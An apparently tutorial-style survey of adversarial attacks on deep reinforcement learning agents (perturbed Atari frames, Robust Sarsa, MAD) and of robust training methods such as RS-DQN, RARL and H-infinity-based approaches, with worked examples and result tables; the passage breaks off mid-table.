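DQN needs an adjustment before FGSM can be used on it, because it picks the action with the highest value. Suppose a Pong agent gives moving up a value of 2, staying still 1 and moving down 0. A tiny change to one pixel shifts these values slightly, but the agent still chooses to move up, so the gradient of its choice is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore used a softmax to convert the values into probabilities, here 67%, 24% and 9%. These do change with tiny changes to the pixels, which gives FGSM a gradient it can use. The probabilities were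 used only to design the attack, and the agent still picked the action with the highest value.

"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" tested attacks on agents for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Some agents were trained with DQN and others with TRPO or A3C, two algorithms that adjust the policy directly. Each agent saw the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.001 often cut the return by half or more, although a change that small disappears when the frame is stored as an ordinary 8-bit image. The DQN agents were generally the most vulnerable.

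Huang and colleagues also let the attacker concentrate the same total change in a few pixels. Four frames contain 28,224 pixel values, so at ε = 0.001 the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In one Pong frame, such an attack added a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. For a given ε, concentrated changes harmed the agents' performance most.

Attackers without access to the agent's network could design perturbations using another agent trained for the same game. These attacks were weaker, especially when the other agent had learned with a different algorithm, but they still lowered the return significantly in most games.

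### When to attack, and which action to aim for

An attacker can also choose when to perturb an agent's observations. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, attacked an A3C agent playing Pong. A3C trains a value function alongside the policy, and in Pong its estimate rises when the agent is about to win a point. Kos and Song applied FGSM only when the estimate exceeded 1.4, which happened on about 120 frames per game. This attack was very effective, whereas perturbing every tenth frame, or about 125 frames per game, did much less harm.

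An attacker can also save computation by reusing perturbations. When Kos and Song computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between, the attack worked as well as one recomputed for every frame. Consecutive Pong frames are similar, so a perturbation computed for one frame apparently still misleads the agent on the frames that follow.

Neither attack considers how bad the new action is, so a needless recharge counts the same as running the cleaning robot's battery flat. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, aimed for the worst action instead, meaning the one with the lowest Q value in the true state. Their attack works as follows:

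1. Compute the direction in which to move the observation so that the worst action becomes more likely.
2. Try several random step lengths in that direction.
3. For each altered observation, find the action the agent would take and look up that action's value in the true state.
4. Show the agent the observation that leads to the lowest value.

They also attacked agents trained with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which handles continuous actions. DDPG trains two networks, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates its Q value, and the attacker uses the critic to judge how much damage an attack does.

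On two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, this attack did more damage than Huang and colleagues' version of FGSM. A version that followed the gradient over several steps did less damage than trying random perturbations and keeping the best. One would expect the opposite with image classifiers. The several-step version kept its final observation without checking it, while the original attack and the random search checked how each candidate affected the agent. Random search is also much easier here than on images, because each observation has only four numbers in the pole task and two in the car task.

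### Learning from attacked frames

The defence built on these attacks follows the training loop for classifiers as closely as it can:

1. Train the agent in the ordinary way until it performs well.
2. Let it continue, and at each step alter its observation with probability p, using an attack on the current network.
3. The agent picks an action from the altered observation. The environment responds to that action from its true state and pays the true reward.
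4. Update the agent with its ordinary learning algorithm, and return to step 2.

Unlike a classifier, the agent has to find the right action by trial and error, and it may get a bad reward without any sign that the observation was false.

The share p of attacked steps therefore affects what the agent should learn. Suppose the cleaning robot's gauge reads full a share p of the time when the battery is half full. Starting from full charge, the sensible policy then has a value of (1 − 9p)/(0.19 + 0.81p). This is 5.26 when p is 0 but negative when p exceeds 1/9, in which case the robot would do better never to clean.

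Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent with FGSM applied to every frame. It became resistant to FGSM, even at budgets much larger or smaller than the one used in training. Retraining with enough random noise also helped, although noise had hardly protected Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers. Kos and Song called these results preliminary and warned that slower, more thorough attacks might still succeed. They also mapped how the network's choice of action changed as they altered a single frame. The map was already fragmented into many regions of different actions before retraining, and it seemed even more fragmented afterwards.

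Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, varied the share of attacked frames, p. They trained DQN agents on Breakout and Pong until they played close to their best, then began attacking frames using FGSM with a budget of 0.004, about one brightness level in 255. At p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, the return fell and then recovered. At 0.8 and 1.0, it did not recover during the experiment. The recovered agents played almost as well as the original agents when no frames were attacked, and better when FGSM altered every frame.

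Behzadan and Munir suggest that the delay before recovery comes from the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which DQN draws random samples to learn from. When the attack begins, the buffer contains almost only clean frames, so the agent cannot adapt until enough attacked frames have accumulated. This would explain the delay, but not why agents failed to recover when attacked frames accumulated fastest.

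Mandlekar and colleagues (2017) applied similar training to simulated control tasks. Their attacker used the size of the agent's control signal as its objective. Pattanaik and colleagues criticise this objective as a rule of thumb that may not produce the most damaging perturbation. They add that the reported results varied widely and that the paper compared the best of several agents instead of their average.

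Pattanaik and colleagues retrained their agents under the critic-guided attack, then tested them with different physical parameters, such as a heavier cart or a longer pole. Across a wide range of settings, the retrained agents earned more reward than agents trained for the same number of steps without attacks. For the car, the gains came mainly when the engine was barely strong enough to climb the hill. This is evidence that false observations in training can prepare an agent for changed dynamics. The tests included no false observations, so they do not show whether the agents could withstand them.

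### Two stronger attacks for testing

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, tested this kind of training much more severely. They began by improving the attacks. For an agent with a critic, the attacker should solve

$$\min_{\hat s\in\mathcal B(s)} Q\big(s,\pi(\hat s)\big)$$

where s is the true state, ŝ the false observation, B(s) the perturbation set around s, and π(ŝ) the action the agent takes when it sees ŝ. The true state appears in Q because the action takes effect there. Pattanaik and colleagues had computed their gradient as if the agent really were in the false state. Zhang and colleagues corrected this and followed the corrected gradient over many steps.

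If the critic is badly trained, even the corrected attack changes observations in the wrong direction, so the agent may look robust when it isn't. PPO has no such critic because it learns only V(s), the value of being in a state.

Their *Robust Sarsa* attack trains a new critic for the agent under test. The attacker freezes the policy, runs it, and records each state s, action a and reward r, together with the next state s′ and action a′. It then fits a Q network by minimising

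$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum is the error of Sarsa, a standard method for estimating the value of a fixed policy. It is small when the estimated value of each action is close to the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The second sum penalises a critic whose estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly, with â ranging over a small box around the recorded action. Without this penalty, the critic's estimate can have steep local slopes that an attacker could follow without lowering the agent's actual return. Zhang and colleagues trained critics with several values of λ and used the critic that gave the most damaging attack.

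The *maximal action difference* attack (MAD) needs no critic. It looks for the false observation that changes the agent's action most. A PPO agent controlling a robot draws its action from a bell curve with mean π(s) and covariance matrix Σ, so the attacker solves

$$\max_{\hat s\in\mathcal B(s)}\big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\big)$$

This is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in TRADES, up to a constant factor, with actions in place of class probabilities. The difference reaches its minimum, zero, at the true observation, so the gradient there is also zero and an ordinary gradient attack starting from that point would never leave it. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to each step so that the attack could move away.

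They ran these attacks on PPO agents controlling three simulated robots: Hopper, which has one leg, Walker2d, which has two, and Humanoid. The budget was 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 for Walker2d, after rescaling the observations to comparable units. These are the average returns of vanilla agents, meaning agents trained by the ordinary algorithm with no attacker:

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
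|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Lowest V(ŝ) | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 734 | 927 | 884 |

The attack in the third row uses V in place of the missing critic and searches for the false observation with the lowest value. The Walker2d agent would have seemed robust if tested with this attack alone, but Robust Sarsa removed four fifths of its return. MAD also missed this weakness, presumably because the largest change in action was not the most harmful one. Even the lowest returns in the table are upper limits on the worst case, since a stronger attacker, such as one trained by reinforcement learning, might reduce them further.

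### Pong and Hopper after adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues followed Behzadan and Munir in attacking half of the frames while adversarially training their Atari agents. They tested the agents with 10-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. Pong ends when one player reaches 21 points, and the return is the agent's score minus its opponent's, so the worst possible return is −21.

| Game | Vanilla, natural | Vanilla, attacked | Adversarially trained, natural | Adversarially trained, attacked |
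|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,126 | 9 |

The training lowered the natural return in all three games and did not raise the return under attack in any of them. Behzadan and Munir had better results in Pong, where, according to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training raised their agents' return under attack from −21 to −5. But Behzadan and Munir tested with FGSM, and image classifiers trained on FGSM had also looked robust until researchers attacked them with PGD.

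PPO fared much worse. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with attacks on half or all of the training steps, using the attack that minimises V(ŝ). Each attacked figure below is the lowest average return under any of the five attacks:

| Robot | Vanilla, natural | Vanilla, attacked | Half the steps, natural | Half the steps, attacked | All steps, natural | All steps, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
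| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 174 | 42 | 6 | 4 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | −11 | −12 | −113 | −115 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 234 | 98 | 141 | 113 |

The vanilla Hopper earned more under the strongest attack than either adversarially trained Hopper earned with no attack at all.

Results for DDPG agents were more mixed across five tasks. Attacking half of the training steps lowered return under attack from 606 to 41 for Hopper and from 142 to 31 for Ant, a four-legged robot. It raised Walker2d's return under attack from 790 to 837, well within the variation between runs. The effect on natural return is unclear because Zhang and colleagues report exactly the same natural returns and standard deviations for these agents as for the vanilla agents in all five tasks, probably due to a copying error.

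### Why the agents learned so little

Hopper's standard reward helps to show whether the agents had become too cautious or had learned badly. It includes one point for every step the robot stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still would earn about 1,000. The PPO agents earned 174 and 6 without an attack, so they must have fallen over early, which means they had not learned the task. The DDPG agent trained with attacks at every step earned 973 in every run without an attack, about what standing still would give. That looks more like caution, but the agent's return still fell to 24 under attack.

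One likely cause is instability, because the attacker adapts to each update, which keeps changing the data the agent learns from. The difference between Behzadan and Munir's agents at p = 0.4 and p = 0.8 fits this explanation. So does the PPO result, where attacking every step led to a lower natural return than attacking half of them.

Attacks also disrupt exploration. If they make Hopper fall within its first few steps, its new experience consists mostly of falls. PPO learns only from recent runs, while DQN and DDPG can also reuse older, better ones from a replay buffer. This could explain why PPO lost the most, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The training attacks also differed between algorithms, and the PPO settings, which another group had tuned for ordinary training, may not suit training under attack.

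Zhang and colleagues themselves point out that the attack used to train the PPO agents also had the wrong objective. It targeted V(ŝ), the value of actually being in the state that the agent falsely observes, when it should have targeted the value of acting on that observation in the true state.

The cleaning robot shows how much these can differ. Half charge has the lower value, 4.74 against 5.26, so an attacker who minimises V always makes the gauge read half. When the battery is full, the robot recharges needlessly and loses about 0.5. When the battery is half full, the gauge is already correct and the attacker does nothing. The attack that would lose the robot almost 15, reporting a full battery when it is half full, never occurs in training. If the gauge always reads half, a fixed rule without memory can do no better than recharge for ever. Training against the wrong attack can stop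 the robot from learning its task and still leave it unprepared for the more damaging one.

Something similar may have happened in Walker2d. Minimising V(ŝ) lowered the vanilla agent's return by less than 1%, yet training against this attack produced an agent that could not walk. But the wrong objective cannot fully explain these failures. DDPG's critic estimates Q, so its attacker could use the right objective, and most adversarially trained DDPG agents still did worse under attack than the vanilla ones.

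Zhang and colleagues conclude that naively applying adversarial training is ineffective for many reinforcement learning tasks. Their results support this for one procedure, in which an attacker falsifies half or all of the observations and the agent learns from the consequences as usual. They did not closely reproduce the variants used by Kos and Song, Behzadan and Munir, and Pattanaik and colleagues, who all began with an agent that already performed well. The results also provide little evidence about training against worst-case perturbations in general. Zhang and colleagues' much more robust agents, SA-PPO and SA-DQN, are trained that way too, but they act on true observations during training, and the perturbations are used to compute a penalty for changes in their actions.

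The order of training seems to matter too. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) compares an adversarially trained DQN with versions that follow a curriculum of gradually harder attacks. In one game, the agent without a curriculum scored 32.4 when not attacked and 0.0 under attack, while the agent with the full curriculum scored 34.0 and 28.8. In another game, adversarial training helped even without a curriculum, but only under the first of three attack settings, where the agent scored 20,160. It scored zero under the other two, and a vanilla DQN scored zero under all three.

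### A separate network for robustness

*Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) had already introduced a way to keep attacked frames out of the part of DQN that learns values. Its agent, RS-DQN, has two networks of the same design. The Q network learns action values in the ordinary way. The student network plays the game and learns to choose the action to which the Q network gives the highest value.

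Separating the student from the Q network lets the student learn through ordinary adversarial training of a classifier, with the Q network's actions as labels. For each stored frame, the Q network picks an action from the clean version. PGD then alters the frame to push the student away from its current choice, and the student learns to pick the Q network's action from the altered frame. The student's mistakes can still affect which states the agent visits, but altered frames no longer enter the value estimates.

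Fischer and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games, using one-step PGD with a budget of 0.004, and tested them with four-step PGD:

| Game | DQN, natural | DQN, attacked | RS-DQN, natural | RS-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 27.9 |
| Bank Heist | 222 | 3 | 113 | 121 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 | 70.3 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 |

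RS-DQN kept most of its natural return under attack in every game. Attacks with 50 steps changed the returns little except in Road Runner, where the return fell to 7,660. The scores for Road Runner and Bank Heist are unreliable because the agents usually mastered only the first level and scored almost nothing on the next. In Road Runner, the standard deviation over the 15 test games was larger than the average return.

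In a second experiment, an attacker also perturbed observations during training, strengthening the agent's current choice instead of weakening it, to make training look successful but leave the agent worse off once the perturbations stopped. RS-DQN performed well, scoring 19.7 in Pong without an attack and 18.1 under attack. Ordinary DQN's return in Freeway without an attack fell to 21.7, but, more surprisingly, it scored 22.5 under four-step PGD and 21.2 under 50-step PGD. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained DQN scored 0.0 in the same game at almost the same perturbation budget. Learning values directly from altered frames therefore doesn't always fail, and the outcome must depend on the kind of perturbation or other details of the training.

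Fischer and colleagues also trained students with a method that bounds the network's outputs for all frames in the perturbation set at once. This method can provide a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the chosen action. The average certified change ranged from 1.1 to 2.0 brightness levels per pixel across games, compared with almost zero for ordinary DQN. Natural return fell slightly in Freeway and Boxing but sharply in Pong, from an average of 20.2 to 5.1.

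The student's performance is limited by its labels, which the Q network chooses as if observations were always accurate. This works when an altered frame still contains enough information to identify the real situation, as a Pong frame does after a change of one brightness level. It would not help the cleaning robot whose gauge can read full at half charge. The Q network would label one full reading "clean" and another "recharge", and the student could not match both. The method also needs a short list of actions to choose labels from. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to apply it to robots such as Hopper, whose actions are continuous.

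## Simulated robots trained against an adversary that applies forces

An attacker who falsifies observations can harm an agent only through the agent's own decisions. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes a more direct method, RARL, in which the attacker pushes a simulated robot's body while the agent sees the robot's true state. The attacker is a second policy, also trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

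Pinto and colleagues wanted controllers that could withstand modelling errors, rather than real attackers. A real robot's mass and friction never quite match the simulated values, so a controller trained in a simulator may fail on the robot. The researchers reasoned that such errors act like extra forces. If a floor has more friction than the simulator assumed, the foot behaves as if something were pushing against its motion. An agent that can withstand any force within a limit should therefore withstand many modelling errors, without anyone listing them in advance. The argument covers only errors that the adversary's forces can imitate, such as a slippery floor, but not a broken joint sensor.

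### A game with a value in every state

RARL is a zero-sum Markov game, in which two players act at the same time in a shared environment. Lloyd Shapley studied such games in 1953, and Michael Littman brought them into reinforcement learning in 1994. In state s, the agent picks an action a and the adversary picks a disturbance w. The environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, w), the agent receives the reward r(s, a, w), and the adversary receives −r(s, a, w). The value of a state satisfies

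$$V^*(s)=\max_{p}\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p,\,w\sim q}\Big[r(s,a,w)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,w)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

where p and q are the probabilities with which the players choose their moves. If each has finitely many moves, von Neumann's theorem applies in every state, and swapping the max and the min leaves the value unchanged.

Suppose a robot braces on its left or its right at each step, while the adversary pushes from the left or the right. If the robot braces on the side the push comes from, it gets a reward of 1 and continues. Otherwise it falls and gets nothing, and the run ends. The robot's best plan is to toss a fair coin at every step. With γ = 0.9, the equation becomes V = ½(1 + 0.9V), so V is about 0.91. A robot that always braced left would have a value of 0, because the adversary would push from the right.

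An exact solution requires repeatedly solving a small game like this for every state. Pinto and colleagues thought this would take too much computation for robots with continuous forces, so they trained two neural networks instead.

### Taking turns

Each player can treat the other as part of the environment, which lets both use an ordinary learning algorithm. Pinto and colleagues chose TRPO, which limits how far one update can change a policy. Training goes as follows:

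1. Give both policies random parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the two policies together in the simulator and use the agent's rewards to improve the agent. Repeat for a set number of updates.
3. Freeze the agent and improve the adversary in the same way, with the rewards negated.
4. Return to step 2.

The adversary carries over from one round to the next, so it is usually only partly adapted to the current agent. In PGD training, by contrast, the attack starts over on every image.

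The maximum force the adversary can apply takes the place of ε. Pinto and colleagues connected this limit with a measure from robust control, the average return over the worst few per cent of possible conditions. A higher limit makes the agent train on worse conditions, but they gave no formula for converting the limit into a percentage. The method reduces to ordinary training when the limit is zero, and training becomes unstable when the limit is so high that the agent can never succeed.

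### Six robots in a simulator

The experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task from different random starts and compared RARL with TRPO alone. An early version of the paper covered five tasks, and Pinto and colleagues added a sixth, Ant, in the published one. The returns below are for the best policy of each kind, tested without any disturbance:

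| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Ant | All four feet | 5,299 | 5,482 |

RARL's best policies had returns 3% to 8% higher than the baseline's on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, and about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. Its advantage was clearer in the average return across all 50 policies, which was higher on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d. Since the best policies were about equal on Swimmer and Hopper, the higher averages there must have come mostly from fewer bad runs. The comparison may favour RARL somewhat, because both methods trained for the same number of iterations, but each RARL iteration includes updates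 for two players, each with its own simulated runs.

Hopper's result contrasts sharply with those of the PPO agents trained on falsified observations, which earned 174 or less even without an attack. The experiments differ in many details, but it probably helps that RARL's agent always observes its true state and that its adversary starts as a random policy and improves alongside the agent.

Pinto and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each finished policy. RARL's policies held up better than TRPO's, as expected, since they had trained against the same kind of force. The tests with changed physics were more demanding, because training had never altered the robot's mass or the floor's friction. RARL's returns fell less than TRPO's when the pendulum or the robot's torso became heavier or lighter, and also when the friction changed. When both changed together, RARL had higher returns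 for most combinations on Hopper and HalfCheetah. All these tests took place in the training simulator, so they show robustness to errors in mass and friction but not that the policies would transfer to a real robot.

The adversary's tactics suggest why training against forces also helped with changes in friction. While Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed to counteract gravity and reduce friction. On InvertedPendulum, it used momentum by pushing the pole in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright. The cart then had to go even faster to stay under the pole. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have recovered by slowing down.

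### Roots in control theory

Pinto and colleagues took their formulation from H∞ ("H-infinity") control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance. Its central quantity is the largest factor by which a controlled system T can amplify a disturbance:

$$\lVert T\rVert_\infty^2=\sup_{w\neq 0}\frac{\sum_t\lVert y_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert w_t\rVert^2}$$

Here w is the disturbance and y is the error, the output that the engineer wants to keep small. If half of the current error remains at the next step and the disturbance adds to it, then yₜ₊₁ = 0.5yₜ + wₜ. A steady push of 1 drives the error to 2, while a push that alternates between 1 and −1 produces an error of only about 0.67. No pattern of pushes this size produces a larger long-run error, so the worst-case gain is 2.

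Keeping this gain below some number g is a zero-sum game in which the controller tries to keep the sum of y² − g²w² at or below zero and the adversary tries to raise it. The adversary's force w has no limit, but each push subtracts g²w² from the sum.

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya turned this game into a learning method in their 2005 paper "Robust reinforcement learning". They trained an actor to control the system, a "disturber" to upset it, and a critic to estimate values. Pinto and colleagues describe RARL as an extension of that work to deep networks. They mention Goodfellow and colleagues' training on adversarial images only as related research, and they published their paper in March 2017, three months before Mądry and colleagues published theirs. RARL therefore shares a minimax formula with adversarially trained classifiers but was not developed from them.

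### Uncertain dynamics and uncertain actions

Operations researchers had developed another worst-case model of an agent's environment. A Markov decision process is the ordinary single-agent problem, with known probabilities for what follows each action. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published methods for robust Markov decision processes, which replace those probabilities with an uncertainty set U(s, a):

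$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{P\in U(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

Suppose the cleaning robot's charger may fail up to 20% of the time. Half charge is worth less than full charge, so the worst case is a failure rate of 20%. The value of a full battery falls from 5.26 to 4.77, and the sensible policy is still the best.

RARL defines such an uncertainty set indirectly. Each allowed push leads to different probabilities for the next state, so the force limit determines which dynamics the agent has to withstand. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) identifies two problems in the older work. It was often unclear where the uncertainty set should come from, and the exact methods worked only for problems small enough to list in a table. RARL avoids both problems, but it requires control of a simulator and has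 no theoretical guarantee.

Tessler and colleagues instead let the adversary interfere with the agent's actions. In their probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α, like a sudden shove. In their noisy version, the robot carries out (1 − α)a + αw, a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action w, which is more like carrying extra weight. The single number α defines the uncertainty set, but the set excludes disturbances that don't act through the robot's own motors.

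That number needs care. As with false gauge readings, the cleaning robot does better never to clean once α exceeds one in nine.

The two versions also differ in whether the agent may need to randomise. In the probabilistic version, only one player's action takes effect at each step, so neither player's best choice in a given state depends on what the other does at that step. Tessler and colleagues proved that a deterministic policy is then optimal and that it doesn't matter which player commits first. They also proved that, if every calculation is exact, training converges when the agent repeatedly trains fully against the current adversary and the adversary then moves part of the way towards its best reply. In the noisy version, the two actions interact, so the agent may have to randomise, as in the bracing game.

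With neural networks, they built both versions on DDPG and tuned them on Hopper. On most MuJoCo tasks, both beat plain DDPG when the robot's mass changed or random actions replaced some of its own, and often with no disturbance at all. The probabilistic version did worse than DDPG on InvertedPendulum, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole. Giving the adversary more updates than the agent also lowered performance, although in theory it should make no difference.

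Outside evidence is less favourable. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested the probabilistic version against its own method and found it "lacking in robustness". *Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization* (Kim and Shibuya, 2026) removed the trained adversary. It shows that the most harmful action lies approximately at a corner of the box of allowed actions, so a computer can check all the corners in parallel. Hopper has three motors, so its box has eight corners, but each added motor doubles that number.

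### Why taking turns can go round in circles

Training the robot and the adversary in turns never finds the coin-toss strategy in the bracing game. Against a frozen adversary that always pushes from the left, the robot learns to always brace left, which has a value of 10. The adversary then learns to push from the right, and the value drops to 0. The robot switches to bracing right, the adversary goes back to pushing from the left, and the cycle repeats.

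Small gradient steps do not cure this. Let f(x, y) = xy, where one player chooses x to make f small and the other chooses y to make it large. The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so only at (0, 0) does neither player have anything to gain. With a step size of 0.5, both players start at (1, 1) and move as follows:

| Update | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
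|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (−0.25, 1.75) |
| x first, then y | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.25) | (−0.125, 1.1875) |

When both players update at once, x becomes 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and y becomes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Each round multiplies their distance from (0, 0) by √1.25, about 1.12, so they spiral outwards. When they take turns, y's update uses the new x, so y becomes 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The quantity x² + y² − 0.5xy then stays at its starting value of 1.5, so the players remain on an ellipse around the solution. With smaller steps, they still circle, but more slowly.

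Several later methods are meant to break such cycles. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) trains the agent against a group of adversaries, on the grounds that a single one covers too few disturbances. A robot pushed from both sides, for example, cannot succeed by always bracing left. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) adds noise to the gradient steps, so that training samples from a range of agent and adversary policies rather than searching for a single pair. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (2022) structures the updates so that the agent commits first and the adversary responds. It also softens the adversary's objective to keep the task solvable.

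### A system simple enough to solve

Robots are too complicated for anyone to prove when RARL will work. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, therefore studied it on linear systems with quadratic costs, for which control theory already provides the solution. In one dimension, the state x changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t$$

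and each step costs the agent Qx² + Rᵤu² − R_w w². The last term is the adversary's payment for its force w. Both policies are proportional to the state, with u = −Kx for the agent and w = −Lx for the adversary, so training adjusts just two numbers, K and L.

Their example has A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = Rᵤ = 1 and R_w = 2.0736. Each step then multiplies the state by

$$m=2.7+0.45K+0.15L$$

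The system is stable if m lies between −1 and 1. Otherwise the state never settles, and usually grows without limit. At the equilibrium, K is −5.50, L is 0.88 and m is 0.36. From a starting state x₀, a stable pair of policies has a total cost of

$$\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-m^2}\;x_0^2$$

Training can fail if the agent starts too weak. Zhang, Hu and Başar started at K = −4.6 and L = 0, where m = 0.63 and the system is stable. With the agent frozen, the adversary raises L. At L ≈ 2.47, m reaches 1 and the denominator reaches zero, while the numerator is still about 9.5, so the cost grows without bound as L approaches this value. The adversary therefore has no best reply, and its updates make the system unstable no matter how small the steps are.

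To prevent this, K must satisfy a *robust stability* condition, which in H∞ terms requires the worst-case gain to be below 1. For this system the gain is

$$\frac{0.15\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1.44\,\big(1-|2.7+0.45K|\big)}$$

It equals 1.33 at K = −4.6 and 0.75 at the equilibrium. Without an adversary, any K between about −8.2 and −3.8 stabilises the system, but only values between about −6.66 and −4.95 meet the stronger condition.

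An agent can make the system unstable by training too long against a frozen adversary. Suppose the agent starts at K = −6.6, which meets the condition, and the adversary reaches its best reply, L = −2.56, after 100 updates. The adversary is then frozen while the agent trains. The adversary's force is proportional to the state x, and the penalty on that force subtracts about 13.6x² per step from the agent's cost. The rest of the agent's cost is (1 + K²)x². Once K has weakened to about −3.5, the subtracted term is larger than the rest, so the agent gains by letting the state grow. It keeps weakening its control until the system becomes unstable near K = −2.9.

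This failure cannot take quite the same form in Pinto and colleagues' game, where the adversary's force is limited but not penalized. Both this failure and the chase in the bracing game happen because fully training an agent against one frozen opponent teaches it to exploit that opponent.

Zhang, Hu and Başar's fix starts from a K that meets the robust stability condition. For each K, the adversary trains until it reaches its best reply, and then the agent takes one small step. Under the condition, the best reply is unique, so the agent's step follows the true gradient of the worst-case cost, as in Danskin's theorem. They proved that if the steps are small enough, every later K also meets the condition, and K converges to the equilibrium. After N steps, the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/N.

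To find a starting point, they take any K that stabilises the system without an adversary and adjust it until the worst-case gain falls below 1. In the example, K moves from −4.6 to about −4.95. From there, training reached the equilibrium quickly even when the players alternated single updates. However, they found that training could still fail from a good start when the adversary made several updates per round without reaching its best reply.

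The proof requires a fully trained adversary at every step, yet Tessler and colleagues got worse results when they trained the adversary more. These findings are compatible because a neural network with random parameters is far from robustly stable, like the start at −4.6. Tessler and colleagues also fixed the total number of training steps, so training the adversary more left the agent with fewer updates.

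### Limiting the adversary's strength

Many researchers deal with instability by weakening the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) sets a separate force limit for each task, from 1.0 for a walking robot down to 0.0005 for a two-link arm called Acrobot, because larger forces made the agent's policy collapse in sensitive tasks like Acrobot. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) explain that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. They add a stability constraint from control theory to the training.

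Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, change the objective instead. Their method, CoDRA (MMDDPG in an earlier version), has the adversary maximise a ratio and the agent minimise it:

$$J=\frac{J_1}{J_2}=\frac{\text{total discounted cost}}{\text{total discounted squared force}}$$

Doubling every force quadruples J₂, so it benefits the adversary only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. If the cost rises from 10 to 30 while J₂ rises from 1 to 4, the ratio falls from 10 to 7.5. Lee and Lee take the logarithm of the ratio, which gives the adversary the gradient

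$$\frac{\nabla J_1}{J_1}-\frac{\nabla J_2}{J_2}$$

The method rescales the agent's gradient without changing its direction, so it affects the agent through the disturbances the agent meets in training.

As defined, the ratio rewards an adversary for applying almost no force, because J₂ is then close to zero and the ratio is very large. Lee and Lee add 1 to each denominator in their updates, which stops this incentive from growing without limit. They took the ratio from H∞ control, but they stress that it carries no H∞ guarantee, because it is computed for one trained adversary rather than the worst possible one.

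They compared CoDRA with other DDPG-based methods, including their own version of RARL, over 20 random starts. The tests used constant forces and changed masses, with no trained adversary present. These are the average costs on InvertedPendulum, where lower is better:

| Training | No force | Force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
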